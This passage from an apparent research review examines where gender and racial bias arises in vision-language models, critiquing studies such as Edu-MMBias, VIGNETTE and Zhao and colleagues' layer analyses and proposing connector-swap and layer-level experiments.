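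Other studies address the question less directly. *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation* (2025) probes the image encoder's vectors for demographic labels and concludes that the encoder is an unlikely source of bias. However, it studies generated pictures and does not compare vectors before and after a connector. *BioPro* (2025) describes biased captioning models as projecting gender-neutral pictures into male or female regions. This resembles what connector B does, but the paper presents it as the intuition behind a method for correcting bias. Comparing LLaVA-1.5 with InstructBLIP would not isolate the connector's effect either, because these models also differ in their image encoders and training.

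### A connector-swap test

The missing experiment would keep one image encoder and one language backbone frozen and train several connectors between them. Half would be MLPs and half Q-Formers. Within each type, some would be trained on ordinary captions and others on a set of the same size in which every job appears equally often with women and men. Each version would need several training runs from different random starting weights, to show how much results vary by chance.

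This is feasible, because Krojer and colleagues have trained nine such models, combining three encoders with three backbones. They trained only the connector, a three-layer MLP, for 12,000 steps of eight examples each. The resulting captions averaged 6.0 out of 10 for quality, against 8.5 for the finished Qwen2-VL-7B, so the models were crude but usable. *Cambrian-1* (2024) reports that more connector training data improves performance, so all the connectors should get the same amount.

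Fraser and Kiritchenko's pictures of people of different races and genders in identical surroundings could provide test material. For matched pictures of a woman w and a man m, the bias is

$$G=\operatorname{mean}\big[p_{\text{nurse}}(w)-p_{\text{nurse}}(m)\big]$$

Researchers would measure G before the connector, after it and in the final answer. The first two measurements need job probes trained on equal numbers of women and men in each job. Because an MLP outputs 576 vectors and a Q-Former 32, the probes would have to average the vectors or combine them with attention. A gender probe and an ordinary accuracy test would show whether a connector has simply lost information.

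| Result | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| G rises across the connector and in the answers with ordinary captions, but much less with balanced ones | The connector learned the association from its captions |
| G is already large before the connector and stays the same after it | The encoder introduced the association |
| G is near zero on both sides, but the answers are biased | The backbone supplies the association |
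| One connector gives less biased answers, but gender is harder to read from its output | The connector discards gender, and the stereotype may lie elsewhere |

The first result would suggest that the connector contributes to the bias, provided that gender stayed equally readable and accuracy stayed the same. Comparing captions matters more than comparing connector types, because an MLP and a Q-Former that produced equally biased answers might both have learned the same association from the same captions.

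G could also rise across the connector only because the association became easier for a probe to read. To check this, researchers could shift the connector's output just enough to remove the lean toward "nurse" while leaving gender readable, then see whether the model's answer changes more than it does after a random shift of the same size.

Freezing the backbone makes the connector's effect easier to isolate, but LLaVA's usual training updates the connector and backbone together in its second stage. During that stage, an association that starts in the connector could become part of the backbone's weights, so the researchers would need to repeat the measurements after joint training.

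## How much of the bias remains when the image is removed?

Most of a model's bias can remain without the image if the text still identifies the person's group. In stories about a man and a woman, six models mostly showed the same gender biases without the picture. But when GPT-4o judged students of different races, its bias was close to zero with text descriptions and large with portraits. Its language backbone may still have racial stereotypes that safety training suppressed only for groups named in words.

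### Four versions of one question

Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model calls a female doctor a nurse. They could show the model her photograph, replace the photograph with a description ("a woman in a white coat in a hospital corridor"), send the question with no image, or send it with a blank image.

Comparing a model's responses to a photograph of a person and to a written description shows whether it treats the person's group differently in images than in text. Other differences between the two inputs usually affect the comparison, since a photograph also shows the person's age, expression and clothes.

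Sending the same question without the image keeps the wording fixed, so any change in the answer comes from the image input. This works only if the question itself states the person's gender.

A blank image still sends vectors through the image encoder and connector, but they carry no information about a person. It therefore splits the effect of removing the image into two parts. If b is the bias score, then

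$$b_{\text{photo}}-b_{\text{none}}=(b_{\text{photo}}-b_{\text{blank}})+(b_{\text{blank}}-b_{\text{none}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of what the photograph shows, and the second is the effect of having any image input.

### Stories about a man and a woman

*From Individuals to Interactions* (Xu and Wang, 2025) tests six models on three of these versions. Each of its 1,440 prompts names a male and a female character, describes their relationship (such as hackathon teammates) and asks for short profiles and a story. The paper scores the results on eight measures, including how warm each character's traits are and which character drives the plot.

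One measure is social status. Another language model, GLM-4-9B, labeled which character in each story had higher status, if either did. The score is the percentage of stories in which the man ranks higher minus the percentage in which the woman does, counting only stories with a difference in status.

| Model | With picture | No picture | Blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.0 | 0.6 | 8.6 |
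| Phi-4-Multimodal | −2.6 | −3.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.9 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | −1.5 | −10.0 | 19.5 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | −3.9 | −5.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o | −13.1 | −8.4 | 1.1 |

Removing the image did not change the direction of any status score. Across all eight measures and six models, 44 of 48 scores kept their sign, three changed sign and one rounded to zero. The sizes of the scores changed more. For example, Janus-Pro's tendency to give women warmer traits shrank from 7.9 points to 2.1.

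With a blank picture, all six models favoured men on status, a reversal for four of them. Removing the picture moved GPT-4o's score by only 4.7 points because two larger effects partly cancelled out. The content of the picture accounts for −14.2 points and the presence of an image input for about +9.5. Xu and Wang conclude that a blank image is not equivalent to no image, so a study that uses only one of these controls could misjudge how much the picture matters.

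The reversal is less certain. The standard error of the status score would be at least 2.6 points if each model wrote one story per prompt, and about 1.3 points if it wrote four. The blank-picture scores for Phi-4, Gemini and GPT-4o are therefore hard to distinguish from zero. The blank image clearly removed GPT-4o's lean toward women, but may not have created a lean toward men.

Janus-Pro has the largest reversal, but with a blank picture it scored 0.000 on all three measures that depend on parsing its sentences. It probably failed to write normal stories in that condition, so its status score may come from very few stories.

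The measured bias also depends on the judge. When a different language model, Mistral-Small-24B, judged the stories written with pictures, both Qwen models switched from favouring men to favouring women. Only GLM-4-9B judged the two controls.

These results show that the text is enough to produce gendered stories, but they provide little evidence about stereotypes in the image encoder. The characters' names reveal their gender in every condition, and the researchers kept only pictures that gave the man and the woman equal prominence and contained no obvious stereotypes. A model could have strong visual stereotypes that such pictures would not trigger.

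### What pictures add when the words name a nationality

*VIGNETTE* (Raj, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows a model two generated people from different groups side by side, such as two cooks of different nationalities, and asks whom to select for a role. The benchmark covers 75 activities, 26 nationalities and other traits such as age and religion. The study measured how often a model selects a group when it is one of the options, then compared the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 with and without the pictures.

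Llama 3.2 selected British, Scottish, European and Hispanic people more often when it was given pictures, and Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Pakistani people more often when it was not. Raj and colleagues conclude that the vision component favours Europeans and is biased against Asians.

The shift is evidence that pictures change the choice, but not necessarily that they make it less fair. Suppose the model selects a Thai candidate over a British one 60% of the time from text alone and 50% of the time with pictures. The pictures have lowered the Thai candidate's chances but also removed the bias. This possibility is realistic because the models selected Asian and Indonesian people more often than Caucasian people in the main results, which combine three models and were all obtained with pictures.

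The answer options name the groups even when the model sees the pictures, so the experiment measures what pictures add to words rather than comparing the two. In a separate check, Raj and colleagues replaced the names with "the left person" and "the right person". Selection rates stayed similar for many groups, but for several they shifted a lot or reversed. Some of those changes may come from the model confusing left and right, but others suggest that a group's name has its own effect.

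The comparison also doesn't isolate the image encoder. It has no blank-image condition, so part of the shift could come from having an image input at all. The pictures may also differ in more than nationality. For example, a Pakistani cook and a British cook might be wearing different clothes in different kitchens. Two people who checked 1,200 of the generated images reported using clothing to recognise the group in about 70% of them and the background in over 40%.

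### Little bias in words, much more in portraits

*Edu-MMBias* found the sharpest contrast between text and images. In one test, GPT-4o recommended one of two equally qualified students who differed in a single attribute, such as race. In another, it matched students with positive or negative labels and rated its confidence. The researchers compared its answers to generated portraits with its answers to text descriptions.

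Both tests produce an index from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no bias. The table shows the distance from 0.5, so the maximum is 0.5.

| Attribute | Association, text | Association, image | Recommendation, text | Recommendation, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.012 | 0.215 | 0.009 | 0.187 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.045 | 0.172 | 0.063 | 0.154 |
| Health | 0.038 | 0.141 | 0.045 | 0.128 |
| Gender | 0.021 | 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.060 |
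| Hobbies | 0.015 | 0.042 | 0.010 | 0.035 |

If GPT-4o always made a choice, a score of 0.187 for race would mean that it favoured one side about 69% of the time. None of the text results was statistically significant. With images, the results were significant for race, socioeconomic status and health, but not for gender or hobbies.

The paper describes images as a backdoor that reactivates entrenched stereotypes, but a distance from 0.5 does not show which group benefits. Elsewhere in the study, most models favoured students from poorer backgrounds, which is a bias but not the usual stereotype.

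The low text scores could also hide a strong bias, because the recommendation test counts a refusal as a neutral 0.5. If the model refuses a share r of the questions and favours one side in a share p of the rest, its score is

$$\text{severity}=(1-r)\,|p-0.5|$$

Suppose GPT-4o refused 95% of the text questions about race and favoured one side in 68% of the rest. Its score would be 0.05 × 0.18 = 0.009, the same as the reported figure, even though its choices when it did answer would be almost as biased as those it made with images. Refusals would also pull the association score toward 0.5, because the formula gives them no points in either half of the test. Comparing refusal rates for text and images would show how much of the difference in scores is due to refusals.

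The portraits probably contain more information than the descriptions. The image generator was instructed to suggest income through clothing and hobbies through posture, setting or accessories. Human reviewers and an AI model checked the portraits and rejected about 1.5% of the candidates for containing explicit stereotypes. Subtler differences in grooming or expression could have passed, and GPT-4o may have responded to them.

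### No association, or an association that training suppresses?

Differences in attributes and tasks may explain why *Edu-MMBias* appears to contradict Xu and Wang's finding that bias persists without images. Both studies tested GPT-4o, but Xu and Wang measured gender bias, which was not significant in *Edu-MMBias* even with images. They also asked for stories, in which a model can express a stereotype without explicitly judging anyone. A direct choice between a Black student and a White student is much more likely to resemble the examples that developers use in safety training.

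Low bias in text has two main explanations. The language backbone may lack the association, in which case the image encoder or connector must supply it when the input includes a portrait. Or the backbone may have the association, but training has suppressed its effect on the model's answers when the text mentions the group. The portrait might then contribute only the student's race, and the stereotype would still be in the backbone.

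Other studies make suppression plausible. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* measured how often models refuse direct questions about people in pictures. Across four benchmarks, GPT-5 refused 49% to 97% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 81% to 100%. Refusals fell to zero when the researchers gave the models other tasks, such as writing a story about an imaginary person, and attached the picture as the user's own photograph. But the characters' jobs and personalities varied with the user's gender. On a scale from 0 to 100, the bias score for stories was 14.5 for GPT-5, 21.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.3 for GPT-4o. Chance differences push this score above zero, but the comparison shows that a model can refuse nearly every direct question and still produce different stories for women and men.

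The refusal rates also complicate the backdoor explanation, because these models refused even when the questions came with pictures, so at least some of their restraint with text carries over to images.

The same study found gender bias in the text-only Qwen2.5-7B when a sentence revealed the user's gender, so that model can produce the association from words alone. In GenderBias-VL, the open models' visual and language biases also largely agreed. Neither result is evidence about racial bias in GPT-4o.

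Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by testing the same open language backbone on text alone, before and after safety training. If its racial bias is large before training and small afterwards, suppression is the better explanation. If the bias is small both times, the backbone probably lacks the association. They should also use indirect tasks, such as stories about a student whose race appears in the prompt, because either explanation could account for a low score on direct questions alone.

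Researchers could also print the text description on an otherwise blank image, after confirming that the model can read the printed words. The model would then receive the same facts as in the text condition, but through the image encoder and without a face or clothes. If the bias appeared, the model's restraint would seem to depend on whether information arrives as text or as an image. If it did not, the bias would more likely come from the portraits' extra details or the encoder's own associations.

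Activations could provide more direct evidence, because a text description might move them toward a stereotyped trait in the middle layers even when the final answer stays neutral. Marin-Llobet and colleagues made a start on this by comparing text and pictures, though their comparison concerns gender and jobs.

### Ignoring the picture is a different problem

Researchers also use "language bias" for a model's general tendency to answer from familiar word patterns and neglect the picture. This is not a social bias. A model that answers "doctor" whatever the picture shows will be wrong about every nurse, but it will treat women and men alike.

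Biased word associations and underuse of the image can combine when the question mentions gender. Suppose a picture shows a woman performing surgery and the question is "What is her job?" A model that makes little use of the picture may answer "nurse" because of the word "her". Removing the picture would leave the answer unchanged, which correctly suggests that the words are responsible. But the model might have recognised the surgeon if it had used the picture more, so underuse of the picture is also part of the problem.

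Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, studied how this habit develops during instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to answer requests. They measured how much training raises the probability of the correct answer with and without the picture:

$$R=\log\frac{p}{p_0},\qquad B=\log\frac{q}{q_0}$$

Here p and q are the answer's probabilities with and without the image during training, and p₀ and q₀ are the same probabilities before this stage. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, R and B rose almost identically. Chen and Li take this as strong evidence that the improvement comes from text.

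A model can gain equally with and without the picture and still use the picture. Suppose the answer's probability rises from 10% to 40% with the picture and from 5% to 20% without it. Both gains are log 4, and the picture doubles the probability before and after. Equal gains show that the picture's contribution did not grow. Some of the shared gain may come from learning the style of the answers, which doesn't require a picture.

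Chen and Li also trained LLaVA-NeXT-3B with its image encoder frozen. Several benchmark scores fell slightly, for example from 56.1 to 54.5 on questions about text in photographs, but the model's reliance on language developed in almost the same way. They conclude that this reliance comes mainly from the training objective, which rewards likely answers, and not from whether the encoder can keep learning. A different encoder might still help. Qwen2.5-VL-3B relied less on text than LLaVA-1.5-7B in a later stage of training, and Chen and Li suggest this is because its encoder is stronger, though the models also differ in other ways.

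We can't apply the freezing result to social bias. A frozen encoder keeps whatever stereotypes it learned from captions, so freezing it could leave both the neglect and the stereotypes unchanged for unrelated reasons.

Fang and colleagues measured how strongly each of five finished models prefers its own wrong guess to the correct word when given only the sentence. In all five, a stronger preference went with more wrong answers once the model was also given the picture. When a model had answered every question about the visual evidence correctly, its final answer was right 90% to 96% of the time if the preference was very strong, compared with 93% to 98% otherwise. Accuracy was lower with a very strong preference in all five models, by 1.8 to 7.8 points, but no single drop is clearly beyond chance.

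Reducing neglect of the image could decrease or increase social bias. During instruction tuning, Chen and Li penalised gains that did not depend on the picture, and the number of false statements in 100 image descriptions fell from 155 to 121. A model trained this way might respond more to the surgeon's instruments and stop labelling her a nurse. It might also respond more strongly to her face, which would increase the bias if the image vectors or the backbone link women with nursing. Researchers would need to test the model on matched pictures of women and men before and after the change to find out which happens.

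## Which layers of the language backbone shape the biased answer?

The middle layers of the language backbone carry gender information that models use when they guess a person's gender. It is still unclear which layers turn "this is a woman" into "this is a nurse". In the most detailed layer-by-layer comparison, the language layers appeared to matter most, but the study's design made that result almost inevitable.

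### Swapping one gender word in the question

Zhao and colleagues asked eight models about photographs from FACET and MSCOCO, using 500 samples for each model and dataset. For a picture of a female nurse, the first question was "Is there a female nurse in the photo? Answer yes or no." The second question replaced "female" with "male". The total effect is how much the model's tendency to answer "yes" changes between the two questions.

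The researchers then ran the second question again while partly restoring one layer to its state under the first. If A₀ stands for the layer's activations with the true gender in the question and A₁ for its activations with the reversed gender, the restored activations are

$$A=\alpha A_0+(1-\alpha)A_1,\qquad \alpha=0.4$$

The indirect effect is the answer in the ordinary second run minus the answer with the restored layer. Suppose "yes" falls from 80% to 60% when the gender word changes, and restoring layer 16 raises it to 70%. The total effect is −20 points and the indirect effect is −10, so layer 16's share is 50%. Zhao and colleagues call the full set of layer shares a model's "mechanistic signature". The table shows these signatures on FACET.

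| Model | Total effect | Image encoder layers | Language layer 0 | Language layer 16 | Language layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | −0.116 | 34–35% | 33% | 59% | 65% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | −0.148 | 78–79% | 82% | 107% | 111% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | −0.174 | 44% | 77% | 95% | 96% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | −0.121 | 0% | 11% | 39% | 50% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | −0.197 | 0% | 5% | 25% | 37% |

The paper reports the effects as differences in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. But its appendix lists the total effect for LLaVA-1.5-7B as −0.115 in probability and −0.890 in logits. The LLaVA figures are therefore probably differences in probability, which would mean that changing the gender word lowered the probability of "yes" by about 12 percentage points.

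Some of the reported shares also don't match the effects listed beside them. For LLaVA-NeXT-13B, the paper gives a peak share of 34% at layer 16, but the indirect effect of −0.1102 is 69% of the total effect of −0.1597.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the answer is most sensitive to the language layers, and that LLaVA-NeXT depends more on its image encoder than LLaVA-1.5 does. The second conclusion holds only against the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, because the 13-billion version has a much higher encoder share than LLaVA-NeXT-7B.

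### Effects in an encoder that never receives the question

The encoder shares for LLaVA should all be zero. The question never passes through the image encoder, so changing "female" to "male" leaves the encoder activations A₀ and A₁ identical, and mixing them has no effect.

The results in the appendix suggest that the encoder effects are an artefact. On FACET, they stay between −0.030 and −0.040 across all 24 encoder layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and on MSCOCO they are −0.085 in every layer. If the encoder were processing the gender word, some layers would matter more than others. In another of the paper's tests, the effect at the first and last encoder layers is zero. The full table gives the first and last layers the same −0.040 as most of the middle ones, which does not support Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that the signal is concentrated in the middle of the encoder.

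A constant effect could arise if the run with restored activations differed from the ordinary run in some way unrelated to the layer, such as a difference in the code. The same offset would then probably affect the language layers. Subtracting it gives a rough correction:

| Model and dataset | Encoder share | Language layer 31 share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, FACET | 35% | 65% | 30 points |
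| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MSCOCO | 24% | 28% | 4 points |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, FACET | 78% | 111% | 34 points |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, MSCOCO | 64% | 87% | 23 points |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, FACET | 44% | 96% | 52 points |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, MSCOCO | 48% | 60% | 12 points |

InstructBLIP's encoder effects are below 0.0001, and the correct value is zero with either kind of connector. Zhao and colleagues attribute the small effects to the Q-Former, but in the design by Dai and colleagues the image encoder comes before the Q-Former and receives only the picture.

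The appendix also reports that InstructBLIP's pattern reverses when the question leaves out the occupation. The table shows five of the seven question types the researchers tried.

| Question mentions | Total effect | Language layers | Encoder layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, occupation | −0.311 | −0.095 to −0.274 | −0.026 to −0.032 |
| Gender, occupation, skin, hair colour, hair type | −0.237 | −0.189 to −0.205 | −0.205 |
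| Gender, hair colour | −0.121 | −0.079 to −0.105 | −0.058 |
| Gender, skin | −0.105 | −0.147 to −0.153 | −0.158 |
| Skin, hair colour, hair type | −0.042 | −0.258 to −0.263 | −0.268 to −0.274 |

In the last row, the encoder effect is more than six times the total effect. The occupation does not explain the pattern. The encoder effects are at least as large as the language effects in the second row, where the question includes the occupation, and smaller in the third, where it doesn't. The encoder never receives these questions, so the most likely explanation is an artefact whose size varies with their wording.

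### What the language-layer effects measure

The gender word enters LLaVA at the language backbone, so this experiment could detect real effects only there. It can't show whether the image encoder contributes to bias.

The effect changes with depth. In LLaVA-1.5-7B on FACET, it is −0.040 up to layer 5, −0.065 at layer 6 and −0.080 at layers 9 and 10, and then stays between −0.070 and −0.075. The method makes it hard to tell from this pattern whether something important happens around layers 6 to 10.

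Completely restoring a language layer (α = 1) would have reproduced the answer to the first question and given every language layer a share of 100%, for the same reason that mediation can't separate LLaVA's encoder from its connector. With α = 0.4, a layer's share depends on how the later layers respond to a mixture. Early in the network, later layers may treat a mixture of 60% "male" and 40% "female" as "male". Once the model has compared the word with the picture, a mixture may shift the answer more smoothly. The rise could show where the model makes this comparison, but it doesn't show where the model links gender to nursing.

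It is also unclear exactly what the researchers replaced. They describe replacing a layer's full activations and using a one-number summary only to define a direction, in which case the choice of summary shouldn't affect the result. But at layer 12, the indirect effect is −0.113 with one summary and nearly zero with two others. Layer 16's share in LLaVA-1.5-7B on FACET also varies, from 59% in the main results to 104% in a test of how many layers to sample.

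A more basic problem is that the total effect does not measure bias. A perfect model would answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, for a total effect of −1. The measured effect of about −0.12 mainly shows that LLaVA often ignores the gender word. The researchers average over occupations, but to measure a biased association they would have to compare occupations, for example by testing whether the model accepts "female nurse" for a man more readily than "female pilot".

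Zhao and colleagues base their claim that a model can represent gender without using it on a further analysis, in which the summarised activations looked the same for both questions. But the activations at the last position of the last layer determine the answer, so they must differ if the answers differ. That difference was probably lost in the summary.

### Weakening layers to see whether bias falls

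The researchers also tested whether the layers with the largest indirect effects are good places to reduce bias. They multiplied some of the feed-forward weights in each of six layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B by β, where 1 means no change. They then measured how a bias score changed from its starting value of 0.326 on 1,000 FACET samples.

| Layer | Indirect effect | Change at β = 0.5 | Change at β = 0.7 | Change at β = 0.9 |
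|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 0 | −0.0384 | +0.049 | +0.043 | +0.052 |
| Language 16 | −0.0685 | +0.010 | +0.003 | +0.001 |
| Language 31 | −0.0755 | +0.153 | +0.182 | +0.189 |
| Encoder 0 | −0.0390 | +0.176 | +0.183 | +0.194 |
| Encoder 15 | −0.0404 | +0.158 | +0.160 | +0.161 |
| Encoder 23 | −0.0400 | +0.161 | +0.161 | +0.161 |

The paper reports a correlation of 0.33 between the indirect effect and the change at β = 0.7, and concludes that sensitivity does not identify the best layers to repair. But with only six layers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.66 to 0.90, so the test could easily have missed a strong relationship. The figures in the table instead give a correlation of 0.18, which is positive only because the indirect effects are negative. Using the size of each effect gives −0.18.

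The changes also don't look like the result of weakening a layer. In four of the six layers, the mildest weakening produced the largest change. The change for encoder layer 23 is +0.161 at every strength. Zhao and colleagues suggest this may be because the intervention did not reach that layer. In the standard version of LLaVA-1.5, layer 23 can't affect the answer anyway, because the connector reads the encoder's second-to-last layer. In either case the change should be zero, so the baseline score and the later scores probably differ for some other reason.

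The direction of the change is also uncertain. The paper defines the score as the average probability of "yes" to the question with the wrong gender, so an increase should mean more mistakes, but the paper counts increases as reductions in bias. It also warns that weakening the encoder may make the model answer "no" by default, which would lower the score. The test therefore provides little evidence for or against repairing the most sensitive layers.

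### Reading gender from the image positions

Marin-Llobet and colleagues kept the question neutral and examined how the backbone processes the picture. Their Latent Association Leaning Score (LALS) measures whether the vector at an image position lies closer to female or male words. The researchers convert the vector at position t in layer ℓ with the procedure from Krojer and colleagues, then find its k nearest neighbours among words such as "mother", "actress", "father" and "actor". Each female word counts as +1 and each male word as −1:

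$$\mathrm{LALS}(t,\ell)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in N_k(t,\ell)}g_i$$

Here N is the set of neighbours, g is the value of each word, and k is 20. If 14 neighbours are female words and 6 are male, the score is (14 − 6)/20 = +0.4. A whole picture's score is the average over the 5% of positions that lean most strongly in either direction.

The score responds to gender. When the researchers added a man or a woman to an otherwise identical kitchen, the score moved in the expected direction, mostly at the positions showing the person. Randomly reassigning the words to the two genders removed 98% of the signal. On the ambiguous pictures, the score had a correlation of 0.52 with the gender probe from the same study.

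To study people whose gender is ambiguous, the researchers used an image generator to make more than 800 pictures of faceless or obscured workers in 15 occupations, and a human annotator removed any with visible signs of gender. When asked to describe what the person was doing, the two Qwen models and InternVL2.5 almost never mentioned gender, while LLaVA-1.6 sometimes did. The researchers then asked the models, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?"

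| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | "Male" guesses, range across four models | Lean at image positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% | Male throughout |
| Florist | 66% | 82–88% | Female in the middle, then fades |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88–97% | Female in the middle, then fades |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40–73% | Female in the middle, then fades |
| Nurse | 87% | 33–58% | Female, fades partly |
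| Makeup artist | 98% | 12–40% | Female, fades partly |

When the researchers asked Qwen2-VL to reason before guessing, it wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women, then guessed that the florist was male.

Part of this male default may come from the order of the options. Both versions of the question list "male" before "female", and option order can strongly affect vision-language models' answers. Reversing the order would show how much of the default remains.

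### Why the female lean fades

For nurses and makeup artists, the female lean reached 50% to 80% of the normalised scale about three-quarters of the way through the network, then fell somewhat. For florists, preschool teachers and hairdressers, it levelled off at about 25% to 40% and dropped sharply near the end, sometimes becoming a male lean. Male leans persisted and often grew. The pattern appeared in all four models, though more weakly in LLaVA.

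Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe the late layers as a filter that suppresses only female associations. A simpler possibility is that these layers shift the score for every picture of a person toward "male" by a similar amount. Suppose a florist scores +0.3 (leaning female) and a firefighter scores −0.4 (leaning male). If the late layers lower both scores by 0.3, the florist's falls to 0 and the firefighter's to −0.7, even though the layers treat female and male associations the same way. Pictures without people scored close to zero, which is evidence against a shift in all pictures, but the shift could be limited to pictures of people. Measuring the late layers' effect on pictures that clearly show women would help test this.

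The drop in the final layer also can't cause the model to answer "male", because there is no later layer to carry information from the image positions to the position where the model writes its answer. A drop a few layers earlier could affect the answer, but only if the model still uses the image positions at that depth.

The score may also be less reliable in some layers than in others. Even early image vectors most resemble word vectors from the middle of the backbone, so a peak in the middle layers could partly reflect how well the image and word vectors match. Marin-Llobet and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested how much the curves depend on the conversion procedure. But a poor match alone wouldn't explain why the male lean grows while the female lean fades.

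The pattern doesn't seem to depend on using generated pictures. For Qwen2-VL, the curves for real and generated pictures of construction workers correlated at 0.90. The correlation for nurses was 0.64 and not statistically significant, and the real photographs in that comparison included doctors. Each group had only ten pictures.

### Does the association originate in the image encoder?

In the first of three experiments that bear on the source of these leanings, Marin-Llobet and colleagues changed the colour of one item of clothing and measured the effect at layer 8 of Qwen2-VL's backbone. A pink hat roughly halved the male lean for construction workers, and pink scrubs more than doubled the female lean for nurses compared with blue scrubs.

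This shows that colour affects the score, but not which part of the model links pink to women. The encoder might pass on only that the scrubs are pink, and the backbone might then place pink close to words for women because it learned that link from text.

The second experiment compared the instruction-tuned Qwen2-VL with its base version. The female lean also faded in the base version, though less, so instruction tuning seems to strengthen the pattern but not create it. However, the base version had already learned to process pictures, so comparing the two versions can't separate what the encoder learned from what the backbone learned.

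The third is the text-only comparison, in which Qwen2-VL's female lean grew in the layers nearer the output instead of fading. This is good evidence that the late fade in this model is specific to pictures. It doesn't support the researchers' further conclusion that the associations originate in the image encoder. If anything, it shows that the backbone links nursing with women from the word "nurse" alone.

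The whole pattern could arise even if the encoder had no gender stereotypes. The encoder might pass on visual details such as scrubs and a hospital corridor, the early layers of the backbone might identify a nurse from them, and the middle layers might add the link to women. For florists and hairdressers, the female lean grew through the early language layers, as this explanation predicts. But nurses already leaned female in the early layers, and that lean could have come from the encoder or connector instead.

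The nine models that Krojer and colleagues built from three image encoders and three language models would allow a better test. One of the encoders, DINOv2, was trained on images without captions. If models using DINOv2 still associated nurses with women, the encoder could not have learned that association from captions, and the connector or backbone would be a more likely source. If the association instead varied with the encoder but stayed similar across language models, that would support Marin-Llobet and colleagues' conclusion.

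### Changing the middle layers

The appendix of the same paper offers the strongest evidence that the middle layers matter. The researchers calculated a gender direction from the difference between Qwen2-VL's average vectors for female and male words, and removed it from every image position at layer 16. The female lean fell by roughly 60% to 90% for the occupations that had one. The share of "female" guesses fell too:

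| Occupation | "Female" guesses before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 65% | 30% |
| Preschool teacher | 60% | 40% |
| Librarian | 50% | 40% |
| Pilot | 45% | 30% |
| Firefighter | 0% | 0% |

With 20 pictures per occupation, the change is 7 pictures for nurses and only 2 for librarians. The drop in four occupations still makes it likely that the model uses gender information at this layer. It also shows that the late layers don't completely suppress the female signal, since otherwise removing it earlier would make no difference.

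The reverse experiment had larger effects and a better control. The researchers calculated another direction from pictures of people who were clearly women or clearly men, and added it while the models processed pictures from three occupations they usually labelled male. Adding it in the middle layers of Qwen2-VL raised the share of "female" guesses from about 22% to 100%. In LLaVA-1.6, the share reached about 97%. Adding a random direction of the same size changed the share by only a few points.

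Adding the female direction in the late layers had no effect, possibly because the model has already extracted the relevant information from the image positions by then. But the researchers point out that activations are several times larger in late layers, so the same addition is proportionally smaller there.

These experiments show that both models use gender information from the middle layers when asked about gender. They don't show where a florist's shop became associated with women, because adding the female direction is much like showing the model a woman. The test also asks the model to infer gender from an occupation, and the layers involved may differ when it infers an occupation from gender, as in the doctor and nurse example.

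### Even-handed answers in the last ten layers

*Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"* (Lan, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) asked models for opinions, such as which gender is more likely to do a better job as a computer scientist. The models received no picture, one picture or a pair of pictures showing both genders. They chose from eight words, four expressing a preference ("male", "female", "man", "woman") and four expressing none ("both", "equal", "similar", "same"). The fairness score is the share of answers without a preference. Picking words at random would score 0.50, so LLaVA-1.5-13B's score of 0.55 on gender in one dataset is weak evidence of even-handedness.

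When LLaVA-NeXT-13B received text about men and a single picture, showing a man, it gave fewer neutral answers and more answers that men were better at the job. Qwen2.5-VL-32B showed a smaller shift.

To see how the answer develops, the researchers sent the activations from each of the last ten layers to the model's output stage and recorded the resulting word. Fairness rose and fell between layers, then dropped suddenly at the last one. They describe fairness as peaking in intermediate layers, but their curves cover only the last ten, which in a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA are the final quarter of its 40 language layers. The peak could also be partly an artifact of the method, because the output stage is designed to decode the last layer and may decode earlier ones inaccurately.

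The final drop occurred both with pictures and with text alone, so it is probably not specific to visual information. Marin-Llobet and colleagues, by contrast, found the late fade in LALS with pictures but not with text. Both results could be correct, because LALS is measured at the image positions, while Lan and colleagues measured the developing answer.

### Steering the late layers with RES-FAIR

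Lan and colleagues used these readings to build a debiasing method, RES-FAIR, that needs no retraining. For each of the last ten layers, they take the activations at two points, as they enter the layer and after its attention step. They send each set to the output and label it fair or biased according to the word it produces. Averaging the activations with each label gives a fair direction f and a biased direction b. The paper then defines the new activations as

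$$v_{\text{new}}=\lambda_2P_f\big(\lambda_1(v-P_bv)\big),\qquad P_u=\frac{uu^{\top}}{u^{\top}u}$$

where v is the layer's original output, P with subscript u keeps only the part of a vector that lies along u, and both λ values are 0.2.

The researchers can't have used this formula exactly as written. Whatever v is, the result is a multiple of f, so the model would lose all other information about the picture and the question. It would then do much worse on ordinary questions, but its accuracy on VQAv2, a general benchmark of questions about pictures, hardly changed. The actual method probably keeps part of the original activations.

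The table shows the gender results on PAIRS, a set of matched pictures from Fraser and Kiritchenko. The researchers calculated the directions on a different dataset, which makes the results more convincing. The imbalance column shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the model gives "male" and "female" equal probability.

| Model | Fairness before | After | Imbalance before | After | VQAv2 accuracy before | After |
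|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.235 | 0.221 | 77.92 | 77.63 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.201 | 0.096 | 79.85 | 79.79 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.229 | 0.169 | 78.63 | 78.45 |
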